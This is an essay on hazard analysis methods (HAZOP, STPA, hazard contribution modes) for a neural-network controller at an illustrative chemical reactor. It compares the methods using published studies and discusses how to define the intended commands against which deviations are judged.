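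Teams should be wary of relying on such figures at all. Molloy and McDermid note that learned models' confidence measures are usually not statistically robust, and that a safety-critical use has to allow for some uncertainty even when the model's output indicates none.

The table below collects the pairings. "Illustrative" marks those with no published source.

| Parameter | Words that make sense | Deviation in the reactor | Origin of the pairing |
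|---|---|---|---|
| Value | All eleven | Feed is 11.8 m³/h instead of 10 | Standard practice |
| Direction of response | No, reverse | Cooling command falls as the temperature reading rises | "Reverse": Frempong-Kore and colleagues, for a conventional controller. "No": illustrative |
| Rate of change | More, less | Feed rises by 3.5 m³/h in one minute instead of seven | Illustrative, though close to Zendel and colleagues' "faster" and "slower" |
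| Duration | More, less | Feed stays at 12 m³/h for 45 minutes when the tank has room for 30 | Adapted from *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* and *From Silos to Systems* |
| Ratio to the other command | More, less | Feed is 12 m³/h with the cooling valve 20% open | Illustrative |
| Reported confidence | No, more, less | The network reports 95% when 70% of its commands are right | "More": Chambers, under another name. The rest: illustrative |

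### Adding the state of the plant

With any of these parameters, a command can still be right at one moment and dangerous at another. Taukoor, Wang and Shankararaman (2026) examined this problem in *The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model* for language models that decide whether to allow an operator's typed command. They paired each of 15 commands with two machine states that called for opposite answers. For example, switching on a mixing tank's heater was acceptable at 40 °C but not at 92 °C.

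Four models given the commands without the machine's state could not reliably tell the paired cases apart, even when they also had the safety rules. When they were given the state as well, they got between 0 and 13 of the 15 pairs right. The test was small, and Taukoor and colleagues wrote the commands and most of the rules themselves. But they also proved, independently of the test, that any fixed rule based only on the command must give both cases in a pair the same answer and so get one of them wrong.

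The proof also applies to a clamp, because its only input is the command. The clamp passes a feed of 11.8 m³/h whether the cooling valve is 55% open with cold water or 40% open with warm water. A HAZOP row containing only "more feed" has a similar defect, because the team cannot fill in the consequence without assuming a process state.

One remedy is to give each row an operating mode. Molloy and McDermid say that their tables will need an extra column for this, because misjudging the speed of the car in front has different effects when a car is pulling away and when it is holding its speed. HAZOP already does something similar for batch plants, which make a product in separate steps. In its guidance on HAZOP for batch processes, the UK Ministry of Defence asks for every step and the state of the process during it.

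The reactor might have four modes: start-up, normal running, grade change and shutdown. Suppose the network commands a feed of 10 m³/h with the valve 40% open, which is right for normal running. At start-up, the contents may be at 60 °C and the reaction still slow, so the same commands fill the vessel with unreacted material and keep it from warming up.

However, four modes describe a plant only crudely. The heatwave and the dirty jacket both occur in normal running, so a mode column would not prompt anyone to consider either.

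### Hazard contribution modes

*Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components* (Smith, Denney and Pai, 2020) links outputs to states differently, by classifying how a learned component's outputs can lead the wider system into a hazardous state. Its "modes" are ways of contributing to a hazard, not operating modes. The classification depends on two questions.

One parameter is whether the output is accurate, meaning close enough to a reference, which may be the true answer or, in reinforcement learning, the action that earns the highest reward. The other is whether the performance is expected, meaning that the component does as well in operation as it did during validation. Unexpected performance is behaviour that nobody anticipated or saw during validation.

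Smith and colleagues set the safety threshold on the state of the whole system and then derive the component's threshold from it. Accuracy therefore doesn't determine whether an output is safe, and only hazardous outputs belong to a failure mode.

| Mode | Example from Smith and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Expected and accurate | A lane-keeping system measures its distance from a lane marking correctly, but the marking is one that roadworkers have removed, and the car drifts into the next lane |
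| Expected with error | On an ordinary road, sensor errors make the lane boundary seem farther away than it is, and the car leaves its lane |
| Unexpected and accurate | A drone banks left to avoid an aircraft coming head-on, which earns the highest reward, but the rules of the air require both to bank right |
| Unexpected with error | A car's software misses a pedestrian in dark clothes against a dark background, and the car does not brake |

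The drone is the closest of these to a process controller, because its learned component chooses an action. Banking left is often a good move, but it becomes dangerous when the other aircraft follows the rules and turns the same way.

The reactor can also fail in this way. Suppose the network's reward depends on production and temperature but not on the amount of unreacted material in the vessel. At start-up, the feed rate with the highest reward is 11 m³/h, and the network sends 11.1. The command is accurate by the measure used in training, but reactant builds up in the cool vessel and may react all at once when the temperature rises. The same feed rate could be harmless in normal running at 80 °C. The mode would be "expected and accurate" if the developers had seen this happen in simulated start-ups and not considered it a problem, or "unexpected and accurate" if they had never simulated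 a start-up.

The division between accurate and inaccurate outputs is useful to a HAZOP team because it affects the remedy. Training the network further on its current reward would not help with the start-up feed, since the network is already doing what that reward favours. The developers would have to change the reward, and Smith and colleagues recommend penalising the conditions that lead to hazards. Where the output is inaccurate, they recommend building the component's safety thresholds into its training and testing.

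The division between expected and unexpected is harder to use in a worksheet, because once a team writes down an output, it has anticipated that output. Smith and colleagues use the distinction mainly to choose protections. They think better data and testing may largely deal with the expected modes, while handling the unexpected ones depends more on monitoring and recovery during operation, such as disengaging the learned component.

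The modes are described as a guide to thinking, not a complete list, and the examples are hypothetical. The modes also leave out how a component's contribution depends on other components, which matters a good deal when one network's feed command is safe only with enough cooling. They would fit better as an extra column in the worksheet than as a replacement for the parameters.

### The cost in rows

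New parameters are more expensive than new words, because every parameter can combine with every word. With two commands, one parameter, eleven words and one operating mode, the reactor has

2 × 1 × 11 × 1 = 22 candidate rows.

At an assumed three minutes a row, that takes a little over an hour. With six parameters and four modes, the number becomes

2 × 6 × 11 × 4 = 528 candidate rows,

which takes about 26 hours, or roughly seven half-day sessions for one small node. Three minutes is also optimistic for a row that leads to a real discussion.

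Molloy and McDermid warn of a "combinatorial explosion" and offer two remedies. The first is to model the system at a suitable level of detail. Qi and colleagues split their underwater vehicle into levels for much the same reason. The second is to note when a guide word gives the same results as an earlier one. For example, Molloy and McDermid suggest that "less" may add nothing after "no".

That would be a bad example to follow on the reactor. If no cooling command arrives, the valve stays at 40% and a simple timer can detect the missing command, but if the network sends 25%, the valve closes further and the timer detects no fault. In the spillway study, Frempong-Kore and colleagues also listed different safeguards for the two deviations, with backup communication paths and a watchdog timer against "no" command, and position checks and independent high-level alarms against "less".

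Other cuts are safer. The table below makes them one after another.

| Cut | Rows left | Time at 3 minutes a row | What the team might miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 528 | 26.4 hours | |
| Keep only the words that make sense for each parameter, and count the ratio once instead of once per command | 168 | 8.4 hours | A pair that looks meaningless but would have prompted a useful idea |
| Drop confidence if the network does not report it | 144 | 7.2 hours | A later version that does report it |
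| Drop "reverse" for value, since direction of response covers it | 136 | 6.8 hours | A wrong move in response to something other than the measurement tested |
| Drop start-up and shutdown if ordinary controllers handle them | 68 | 3.4 hours | A network that takes over too soon or does not let go |

The last cut halves the remaining rows but is probably the riskiest, because handovers between controllers are easy to get wrong. For each mode it drops, a team could keep one row to consider what would happen if the network sent a command during that mode. Two such rows would add six minutes.

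Experience with robots suggests that large grids are manageable. *Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML* describes three projects in which analysts worked through the messages, and most of the deviations they considered produced no findings.

| Project | Deviations considered | Deviations worth interpreting | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| PHRIENDS, a mobile robot arm for factories | 1,397 | 589 | 42% |
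| MIRAS, a robotic walking aid | 676 | 163 | 24% |
| SAPHARI, a mobile factory co-worker | 2,196 | 87 | 4% |

Each study took less than half a month of one person's time. That is encouraging, but one analyst did most of the work in each, and experts reviewed it afterwards. In an ordinary HAZOP, the whole team works through every row together, so six people would spend nearly 160 working hours on the full reactor grid.

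The detailed counts from PHRIENDS also show that some pairs of guide word and parameter produced far more interpretations than others. Applied to the values in a message, "other than" gave 98 interpretations from 112 deviations, while "as well as" gave 2 from 71. A leader who had known this beforehand could have dropped "as well as" for that parameter and lost only two interpretations. But the share of deviations worth interpreting ranged from 4% to 42% across three projects of similar complexity, each with a different analyst, so one project's results may not reliably show which pairs the next can leave out.

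Reusing earlier work may be a better way to save time. Molloy and McDermid point to civil aviation, where engineers keep lists of known hazards for standard functions and extend them for new designs. The Airbus A380 has landing gear that can steer, which adds the hazard of touching down with the wheels pointing the wrong way. A company with several similar reactors could study one grid thoroughly and then examine only what differs at each of the others, including any difference in the network's training.

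The 2016 standard also offers some protection against cutting too much. Primatech quotes its suggestion to end a study with a "common sense check" using a checklist. For the reactor, the checklist could include the struck-out pairs. Reading a few dozen takes minutes, and anyone who sees a meaning in one can ask to restore it.

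## The case for starting from the control loop instead of guide words

A HAZOP looks for departures from what the designers intended, whichever guide words and parameters the team chooses. Leveson objects that some accidents involve no such departure. She would instead start from the control loop and work out which commands could make the plant unsafe, whether or not the designers intended them.

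### Accidents without a deviation

According to Leveson, software doesn't wear out as a pump does. It carries out its instructions unless the computer running it breaks, which is now rare. It leads to a loss when it does what its developers intended but that behaviour is unsafe in the system around it. She attributes most such losses to faulty requirements. The developers made wrong or incomplete assumptions about the plant or the software's job, or didn't provide for some condition of the plant or its surroundings.

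The 2014 explosion at Shell's Moerdijk plant is her main example. Operators were restarting a reactor after a short maintenance stop and warming it with ethylbenzene. Everyone believed that ethylbenzene would not react with the catalyst. Tests had once confirmed this, but nobody had repeated them after the catalyst's composition changed. The two reacted and gave off gas. Meanwhile, the liquid in a separation vessel rose too high, so an automatic system closed the gas outlet to keep liquid out of the flare. This also trapped the gas, and the pressure rose too fast for the relief devices.

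Leveson points out that the automatic system and the relief valves worked as designed. The control computer also worked as designed, but Shell had configured it for normal running, so it gave the operators little or no help at start-up and did not stop the process when temperature and pressure became unsafe. The operators also had no reading of how fast the temperature was rising. They thought the reactor was starting too slowly and added heat.

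The false belief about the catalyst would probably have misled analysts using any method, since people who think a reaction is impossible are unlikely to list it. The closed gas outlet is better evidence for Leveson's argument. Keeping liquid out of the flare and letting gas out of the reactor are both sensible aims, and the hazard came from the conflict between them. A HAZOP team could have found this hazard by applying "no" to the gas flow, but only if they had listed a working safety system among the causes.

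Leveson also says that attempts to extend the traditional methods to software have not succeeded in practice, but she gives no examples. The claim seems too strong if success means finding hazards, because Pumfrey tried SHARD in industry and the HAZOP–UML analysts found many deviations worth interpreting in their robots. It is easier to defend if success means finding flaws in the intended design. Molloy and McDermid, who adapted HAZOP themselves, concede that failure-focused methods do not explicitly assess whether the intended functions are safe. They are also unsure whether newer standards on that question can cope with increasingly complex systems.

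A learned controller only partly fits Leveson's description. Nobody intended the reactor's network to command a feed of 11.8 m³/h in a heatwave. But the developers did choose the reward, and the network may be producing the outputs that earn the most reward, as with the start-up feed that scored best in training but filled the vessel with unreacted material.

### How STPA works

Leveson's alternative is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which has four steps. Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards, which are states of the whole system that could lead to those losses. They then draw the control structure, which consists of the controllers (including operators and managers), the commands they send, the feedback they receive and the process they control. Each controller has a process model, which is its representation of the plant's current state. This is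 a mental model for a person and may be a few variables for a program. Third, the analysts identify unsafe control actions, which are cases where giving or not giving a command would lead to a hazard in particular circumstances. Finally, they work out scenarios that could cause each unsafe control action, such as late or missing feedback that leaves a process model no longer matching the plant.

*A system-theoretic, control-inspired view and approach to process safety* (Leveson and Stephanopoulos, 2014) brought the control view to chemical engineers more than a decade ago. Thomas's *STAMP/STPA Intermediate Tutorial* includes an exercise that applies STPA to a reactor with a toxic catalyst, cooled by water and a condenser. The losses are deaths from exposure and economic loss, and the hazards are a release of the toxic chemical and an inability to make the product. STPA can therefore cover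 lost production as well as safety, as HAZOP does.

The choice of diagram affects what analysts notice. In *A Systems Approach to Safety using STAMP/STPA*, Thomas (2020) observes that piping and instrumentation diagrams, the usual basis for a HAZOP, emphasise physical flows. A control structure leaves out most of the pipes and emphasises the signals.

STPA sorts unsafe control actions into four fixed categories. The table below applies them to the invented reactor and lists the closest guide word for each.

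| STPA category | Unsafe control action at the reactor | Closest guide word |
|---|---|---|
| Not providing the command causes a hazard | The network does not open the cooling valve further while the reactor is warming | No |
| Providing the command causes a hazard | The network closes the cooling valve after the trip has stopped the feed, while the vessel still holds unreacted material | Less |
| Too early, too late or out of order | The network raises the feed before the cooling when production goes up | Before |
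| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The network holds the feed at 12 m³/h after the downstream tank has filled | More, applied to duration |

The STPA categories look a lot like guide words. The main difference is that every STPA entry must include its circumstances, the part that starts with "while", "after" or "when". A HAZOP team can add these, for instance with a column for operating mode, but doesn't have to.

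The earlier HAZOP of the reactor did not produce the case in the second row. Suppose the reactor reaches 95 °C with the cooling valve 90% open, and the independent trip stops the feed. In the network's training data, the feed was zero only when the plant was shut down with an empty vessel and the valve 20% open. With zero feed as its input, the network closes the valve to 20%. The reactant already in the vessel keeps reacting with the least cooling that the clamp permits.

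Every part worked as designed or trained. The trip stopped the feed, the clamp passed a permitted value, and the network sent the command that had always gone with zero feed. A HAZOP team could still find this case under "less cooling", but they would naturally list the trip as a safeguard, and people seldom look for causes among the safeguards. A control structure diagram shows the trip and the network as two controllers acting on one reactor, and no arrow carries the trip's status to the network. The engineers could add that signal or, more simply, have the trip open the cooling valve as well.

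### The fertilizer plant

The most direct evidence comes from a 2022 study by Jamal and colleagues, which Leveson considers the most scientific comparison of the two methods so far. The study examined the carbon dioxide removal system of a working fertilizer plant, a process similar to the acid gas removal that learned agents now control at Fadhili. The fertilizer plant had ordinary automation and human operators, but no learned controller.

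A qualified team carried out the HAZOP before the plant started up. Its leaders had decades of experience, and independent reviewers checked the results for gaps. The study produced 436 actions, mostly about interlocks, alarms, control actions, procedures and familiar deviations such as "no flow".

The plant later had a hydrogen fire. One contributing factor was that a valve supplying seal gas had to shut when the methanator tripped, a requirement the HAZOP had not identified. Seal gas keeps process gas from escaping past a machine's seals, and a methanator converts leftover carbon oxides to methane by reacting them with hydrogen.

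A separate team that knew nothing about the fire then applied STPA to the same system. This team had less than half as many people as the HAZOP team, took less than half the time and was less familiar with the plant. If "time" means hours in session, the STPA team used less than a quarter of the person-hours. It anticipated the causes of the incident and the corrective actions that the plant eventually took.

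The missed requirement is one that a study of deviations can easily overlook. If nobody has designed a signal to shut the valve, there is no signal to combine with "no" or "late". Guide words can still sometimes reveal a missing function. In IEC's alarm example, "reverse" led the team to notice that the platform had no "all clear".

Leveson lists eleven kinds of problem that the HAZOP did not adequately consider. The table below shows six of them, with an invented equivalent of each at the reactor in the right-hand column. These equivalents are judgements, not results of the study.

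| Gap in the fertilizer plant's HAZOP | Possible equivalent at the reactor | Could guide words on the network's commands lead there? |
|---|---|---|
| Safety-critical functions missing from the design | The trip does not open the cooling valve | Only if the team considers what happens after a trip |
| Missing feedback | The network has no input for the product grade | Yes, through "other than" |
| Interactions between controllers | The network closes the cooling valve because the trip has stopped the feed | Yes, through "less", if someone thinks of the trip as a cause |
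| Automation that confuses operators, such as automatic mode changes | The cooling valve passes to a PID loop without an alarm, and the operator blames the network for its moves | Unlikely, because the network's command is not at fault |
| Conflicting commands | An operator raises the feed by hand just as the network reduces the cooling | Partly, through "less", but the operator's command is outside the node |
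| Common causes that defeat redundancy | The network and the high-temperature alarm share a thermometer, which sticks at 80 °C | Partly, since the team may list the alarm as a safeguard |

Guide words have some chance with most of these, but they depend on the team looking beyond the command itself.

### How much the comparison can bear

The choice of plant favoured STPA. The HAZOP team did its work before start-up, and the owners presumably dealt with many of the hazards it found before they could cause an incident. The incidents that still happened were bound to be ones that the HAZOP had missed or that people had not acted on. Checking STPA against such an incident can show that it finds something HAZOP missed, but not how many of the 436 actions STPA would have missed. To find that out, researchers would have to run both methods on a new design and follow up every difference.

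Leveson's account also doesn't include the number of recommendations the STPA team made. Anticipating the fire is more impressive if the team made 50 recommendations than if it made 1,000.

The STPA team did not know about the fire, which is a strength of the study. The team could still have picked up hints, because the people it could question about the system may have known what had happened. The researchers limited the answers to material from before the plant started up, which should have prevented most leaks.

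Some of the people involved had a stake in the result. Leveson developed STPA, and her reference list appears to credit the comparison partly to John Thomas, her co-author on the *STPA Handbook*. This is a reason for people with no attachment to either method to repeat the comparison, but it does not explain why one team anticipated a real fire and the other did not.

Leveson does not mention a separate CHAZOP, so the HAZOP may also have been only half of what good practice requires. Missing logic, unsafe logic and conflicts between controllers are close to what CHAZOP is meant to find. It would be fairer to compare STPA with HAZOP and CHAZOP combined. Even then, a CHAZOP that went through the existing signals one by one could have overlooked a signal that was missing.

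Leveson criticizes the older methods but is cautious about the evidence. She calls HAZOP "a very powerful hazard analysis method" and credits it with looking at deviations as well as failures. She also says that very few scientific comparisons exist, that costs still need comparing, and that STPA may need additions for the process industry.

### A comparison on driverless port vehicles

Researchers at VTT, Finland's technical research centre, got a less dramatic result. In *Hazard Analysis of an Autonomous Container Handling System*, Heikkilä, Malm and colleagues (2023) had separate teams apply the two methods to a planned fleet of driverless carriers, which would move containers around a port on roads shared with trucks, manually driven machines and pedestrians.

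The two teams found mostly similar scenarios in a similar amount of time. Many of the hazards involved commands that came late or in the wrong order, and both methods have prompts for those. The HAZOP team could add guide words for autonomy but found none that the case needed. This is weak evidence against the new words proposed for learned systems, although the team had only two people and studied the coordination of a fleet, not the output of a neural network.

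Heikkilä and colleagues did see differences in what each method encouraged analysts to consider. STPA allowed for hazards caused by a system working as designed. It also covered the feedback that confirms whether a machine has carried out a command, which a HAZOP may overlook. They thought STPA could use analysts' time more efficiently because it concentrates on the worst cases, while a HAZOP also records deviations with no serious consequences.

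That efficiency could lead a team to miss a hazard at a chemical plant. A HAZOP team has to consider "more cooling" even though it looks harmless, and so may remember that unreacted material builds up in a cold reactor. An STPA team would catch this only if it had listed the build-up as a hazard or traced it to one.

Leveson complains that published comparisons often compare expert HAZOP teams with STPA beginners, and the VTT study is open to that criticism. Both HAZOP analysts had years of experience with the method, while only one of the three STPA analysts had used STPA before. The researchers also relied on the participants' impressions instead of counting hazards, and the teams exchanged some ideas while defining the system. The VTT study may therefore understate what STPA can do, while the fertilizer study probably overstates STPA's advantage. Both studies agree that HAZOP gives little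 help when the intended function is itself unsafe, and I would give that point more weight.

### Replies from people who use guide words

Molloy and McDermid accept that methods such as STPA have merit for analysing a whole vehicle, but they prefer a flow-based model for perception because perception software processes information and passes it on. Their argument suggests using different methods for different learned components at a plant. A learned estimator, such as the one in Yokogawa's CENTUM, is much like perception software, so a team could reasonably study its output with guide words. A network that sets valves is a controller in Leveson's sense, so the team could start from the control loop, as STPA does.

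They also report, from experience, that STPA has limitations where a person and a machine share control, as when a driver supervises a car that steers and brakes itself, though analysts can extend the STPA models to handle this. Operators who supervise a learned controller, like those at Yokkaichi, are in a similar position to that driver.

STPA at least includes the operator's decision in the study. Suppose the reactor's feed has just dropped and the network is correctly closing the cooling valve while the reactor is still warm. An operator who does not know about the drop switches the network off and opens the valve fully, and the reactor gets too cold. A HAZOP of the network's commands would find nothing wrong with them. In STPA the operator is another controller, whose process model was wrong because feedback was missing.

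HAZOP practitioners can reply that a well-run study need not be so narrow. Primatech notes that a node can be a control loop, and that teams miss scenarios when they have not fully defined the design intent. If the intent for the reactor's cooling loop included "keep removing heat after a trip until the reaction has stopped", the guide word "less" would lead the team to the closed valve. But someone has to think of that requirement before the study begins, and STPA is partly a method for working out such requirements.

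### Studying the loop before the commands

The comparisons make a reasonable case for drawing the reactor's control structure before applying any guide words to the network. The most useful result might be a list of the inputs the network lacks. Several of the reactor's hazards arise because the network does not receive the product grade, the level in the downstream tank or the state of the trip. A team could find all three gaps in an afternoon by comparing the network's 30 measurements with the circumstances that make its control actions unsafe. The team might find them one at a time, or not at all, if it applied guide words to the commands instead.

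Analysts would still need guide words for the size of a command. STPA's second category covers any command whose presence causes a hazard, so it does not distinguish too much from too little, and neither does SHARD's "wrong value". The *STPA Handbook* says that analysts should consider subcategories, and "more", "less" and "reverse" would work well as these. For example, the entry for the feed could become "more feed than the cooling can handle while the jacket water is above 20 °C".

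STPA's last step can also be difficult. Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, proposes a formal procedure for it, partly because new practitioners may get stuck when they try to explain how an unsafe control action could arise. He also wants a way to check the scenarios for gaps. HAZOP teams have much the same trouble filling in the cause column.

The trouble is worse with a neural network. In a conventional program, analysts can look for the variable that holds the process model and ask how it could be wrong. The reactor's network may have no such variable, so an STPA team could write "the network's process model was wrong" in every scenario, which is no better than writing "network error" in every HAZOP row. For this reason, Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026) adapt STPA in *RL-STPA*, looking for loss scenarios in a drone's learned controller by experiment instead of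 by analysing its control structure.

A plant team can do something similar on a small scale. For the trip scenario, an engineer would set the simulated feed to zero and the temperature to 95 °C, leave reactant in the vessel, and read off the network's cooling command. The engineer uses the control structure to choose which case to run, and process engineers can then see the limit of 20% or 90% open on the screen and judge it.

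## What a command deviates from when no rule specifies it

Every deviation at the invented reactor is a difference between the network's command and the intended command, u*. The values of u* are also invented. At a real plant, someone would have to supply them without a written rule to work from, because a learned controller has none.

Engineers often neglect design intent even on ordinary plant. Primatech's *Design Intent for HAZOP Studies* points out that no universal standard defines what the intent should specify, and that teams often pick parameters from a checklist. This probably does little harm for a cooling-water pipe, because the drawings usually give the intended flow. With the network, a team can pick "feed setpoint" from the list and still have no intended value to compare with a setpoint of 11.8 m³/h.

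When no rule specifies a learned controller's command, the team could compare the command with what the old controller would have sent, an optimum calculated from a model, or an operating envelope, or they could judge it by its effect on the plant. The same command can count as a deviation under one of these references but not under another.

### One command, two days

Suppose the reactor is at 84 °C and the network sends a feed setpoint of 11.8 m³/h. On a cool day, the cooling water is at 20 °C and the valve is 55% open. In a heatwave, the water is at 26 °C and the valve is only 40% open.

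A rough heat balance is enough to compare the two days. If F is the feed in m³/h, V the valve opening in percent, T the reactor temperature and W the water temperature, the reactor warms by

(10F − V(T − W)/24) / 20 °C a minute.

The first term is the heat from the reaction and the second is the heat the jacket removes, both as a percentage of the normal heat load. At the normal settings with 20 °C water, both are 100 and the reactor stays at 80 °C. The formula doesn't account for most reactions speeding up as they get hotter, so it underestimates how hot the reactor would get in the heatwave.

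Each reference needs a definition. Suppose the old controller cut the feed by 0.25 m³/h for every degree above 80 °C. The optimum is the highest feed that brings the reactor back to 80 °C within five minutes with the valve held still. The envelope is the range the clamp allows. The required effect is that the reactor stays below 90 °C for half an hour if neither command changes. The tolerance on a single intended value is 0.5 m³/h, as before.

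| Reference | Acceptable feed at 84 °C | 11.8 m³/h on the cool day | 11.8 m³/h in the heatwave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old controller | 9 m³/h | Deviation, "more" | Deviation, "more" |
| Calculated optimum | 12 m³/h on the cool day, 7.7 in the heatwave | Acceptable | Deviation, "more" |
| Operating envelope | 6 to 12 m³/h | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| Effect on the plant | Any feed that keeps the reactor below 90 °C | Acceptable: the reactor cools to 80 °C in under four minutes | Deviation: the reactor passes 90 °C in about eight minutes |

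### The command of the old controller

If the old controller was a program, it is a convenient reference because engineers can run it alongside the network and compare their outputs every minute. At Yokkaichi the learned controller replaced manual operation, and two operators might well have chosen different valve positions under the same conditions.

The larger problem with using the existing controls as the reference is that every improvement counts as a deviation. BCOOLER, a reinforcement learning controller for the cooling systems of commercial buildings, was tested in live A/B tests at two sites. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports energy savings of 9% at a university campus and 13% at a building with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. BCOOLER could save energy only by sending commands that the existing controls would not have sent, so a team using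 those controls as its reference would have recorded the commands that saved energy as faults.

The old controller may also be less safe than the new one. Song, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *When Cyber-Physical Systems Meet AI*, built a benchmark of nine simulated systems, one of them an exothermic reactor under model predictive control. They trained replacement controllers by reinforcement learning, then used four search programs to look for inputs that would make the system violate its safety requirement. With the reactor's original controller, each program found such inputs in 28 to 30 of its 30 attempts. No program found any with the three learned controllers.

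This result does not prove that the learned controllers are safe, because Song and colleagues also found that such search programs are poorly suited to learned controllers. The result was the opposite for a simulated parking system, where the searches always found failures in two learned controllers but never in the original. For the reactor, however, the old controller's commands would have been a poor standard of correctness.

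A plant can use its old controller as a benchmark for results instead. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, suggest an existing system as one source of acceptance criteria, with a threshold set above or below its current performance. This lets the new controller act differently. Comparing individual commands is still useful for raising questions, since a difference of 2.8 m³/h at 84 °C should be explained, even if the reason turns out to be a good one.

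### A calculated optimum

A model can give a value of u* for every state, so all eleven guide words apply. Measuring deviations from u* is also fair to a better controller, because a network that improves on its predecessor by moving closer to the optimum produces fewer deviations.

However, the optimum depends on what the team uses the model to optimise, and the team cannot learn the plant's aim from the model. If the aim on the cool day is the highest feed that allows recovery within five minutes, the optimum is 12 m³/h, the upper limit of the clamp. If the aim is to get back to 80 °C as fast as possible, the optimum is 6 m³/h, the lower limit. The network's 11.8 m³/h is almost exactly right for the first aim but nearly double the right value for the second.

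It also hides any error that the model and the network share. Suppose developers trained the network on a simulator with a clean jacket, and the HAZOP team calculates u* with the same simulator. Deposits have since cut heat removal by 30%. On the cool day, the simulator still gives 12 m³/h and the network sends 11.8, so the team finds no deviation. But the real reactor warms from 84 °C and passes 90 °C in about 12 minutes.

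Calculating a trustworthy optimum can be too slow for live control but still quick enough for a study of a few hundred cases. A plant might not need the network if it had such an optimum for every minute.

### An operating envelope

An envelope fits IEC's definition of design intent as a range of behaviour. It is also the most permissive reference for a controller that behaves unusually, because any behaviour within the limits is acceptable, however strange it looks to the operators.

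A generous envelope leaves fewer deviations to study. If the envelope is the same as the clamp, no command that reaches the feed loop can count as too high or too low. The team then has little left to study except missing or invalid commands, and the heatwave case drops out entirely.

People may also find it hard to write the limits down. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes how BCOOLER's developers drew up a long list of constraints with the facility managers and Trane, the company that managed the buildings' controls. The managers had never thought about constraints in this way. In some control cycles the constraints conflicted and left BCOOLER with no permitted action. When the developers compared its decisions with those of the existing controls, they found several times that the existing controls had taken actions the new list prohibited.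 They worked with Trane to relax the constraints.

Relaxing the limits may well have been right, but a HAZOP team should want to know in each case whether the new limit was too strict or the old controls had been exceeding a sensible limit for years without anyone noticing.

A team could make the reactor's envelope depend on conditions, for example by allowing no more than 9.5 m³/h when the water is above 24 °C and the valve is less than 45% open. This would catch the heatwave. But each added condition brings the envelope closer to a written control rule, and the plant presumably bought a learned controller because nobody could write a good enough rule.

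### The effect on the plant

Judging a command by its effect removes the need for a reference command u*. A controller passes if it keeps the reactor within its limits and fails otherwise, whether or not its commands match its predecessor's.

A single command rarely has much effect. In the heatwave, one minute at 11.8 m³/h warms the reactor by about 1 °C. The temperature reaches 90 °C only if the network keeps the feed there for about eight minutes, so no individual command is clearly the deviation. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos et al., 2025) argues that in reinforcement learning generally, "safe" is hard to define for one action in one state, partly because people usually do not know how states and actions are related, which is what the program has to learn. The paper suggests judging the sequence of steps instead.

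Their example is a simulated delivery vehicle with eight unsafe zones in its path. A HAZOP established that a total of about 20 time steps in the zones could put the goods at substantial risk, so the safety requirement limits the vehicle to 20. The requirement does not make any particular wheel speed wrong. A similar requirement for the reactor might allow ten minutes above 86 °C per shift.

The team also cannot tell from an effect which command to correct. In the heatwave, the reactor would stay below 90 °C if the network either cut the feed to 10.6 m³/h or opened the valve to 45%. The deviation could be "more feed" or "less cooling", so the team would have to choose one or record both.

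Finally, the team sees only the effects it has decided to check. On the cool day, the reactor temperature would fall to about 72 °C if both commands stayed the same for half an hour. Unreacted material might build up at that temperature, but checking against a limit of 90 °C would not reveal it. The limit can also be wrong, which is Leveson's point about flawed requirements.

### What guidance asks users to specify

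The Liaison Council of Three Ministries on Disaster Prevention of Petroleum Complexes gives a worked specification for a reinforcement learning system that optimises plant operation. The specification separates "risk avoidance" from "performance". To avoid risk, the system must not cause operating conditions beyond the equipment's allowable safety specifications, so the guidelines require the learned component to keep each variable within a corresponding range. For performance in steady operation, the component must propose settings that improve production by a certain percentage.

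For the reactor, a command can deviate from an intended effect, an envelope or a benchmark. Translating the effect into an envelope loses information, because a separate range for each variable, like a clamp, does not restrict combinations of values. For example, the 11.8 m³/h command in the heatwave is within its range and raises production.

The guidelines assume that an operator reviews each proposed setting and makes the final decision, so a person supplies the judgement missing from the specification. No one reviews the settings every minute at the reactor. The Liaison Council also cites an example from Yokogawa and JSR, which then owned the Yokkaichi plant. Their stated aim was to run the plant with less energy than before, which again uses past operation as a benchmark for results rather than for individual moves.

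The Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET), a British professional body, takes a broader view in *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024). It divides a specification into what the user needs and how the system will behave, which ideally match. The first part should not depend on the technology, and engineers should derive it from hazards and accident scenarios, not from whatever data they have.

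IET describes a safety specification as a set of proxies for what people intend. For example, the rule "A vehicle shall not pass a red traffic light" doesn't account for a broken light or a police officer waving the traffic through. Conventional systems have such gaps too, but engineers can trace the behaviour back to a requirement, whereas with AI they may struggle to identify the missing case. IET therefore recommends specifying the required outcomes under all foreseeable conditions, along with a mechanism that keeps the output within a safe boundary.

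Hawkins and colleagues describe a related "semantic gap" between what people implicitly intend and the explicit requirements they write. The gap widens as machines take over complex decisions from people. Developers often treat the requirements as implicit in the training data, but that data is a poor basis for requirements about rare events such as a heatwave.

Either document would give a HAZOP team a usable design intent for the reactor as a whole, but not a value of u* at 84 °C. The team would still need that value to apply "late" or "reverse" to the feed command.

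### Who can state the intent

No single person at the reactor is likely to know all four references. Operators know how they used to run the reactor. A process engineer can set the temperature limit and explain why a cold reactor is dangerous. A control engineer can calculate an optimum, and the developer knows what the controller was rewarded for and which conditions its training covered.

The Liaison Council asks project planners to set the requirements and the field staff who will use the system to review them. IET suggests adding a data scientist to the hazard study, who may recognise failure modes the others miss. IET keeps essentially the standard guide words for deviations and lists AI failures such as "distribution shift" separately, at component level. This separation matches the division between people who can state the intent and people who can name the causes of deviations.

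The team members may not mean the same thing by the name of the controller. Jogia, Alexander and Garnett (2023), in *Ambiguous terminology for advanced control systems can impact the perception of risk*, surveyed chemical and process engineers about the terms "advanced control" and "automation and digitalisation". Of those who completed the survey, 71% said the terms differed, but respondents agreed little when they chose two descriptions of each term from the same list. Everyone had read a definition of advanced control beforehand, but it was very broad, which may have contributed to the disagreement.

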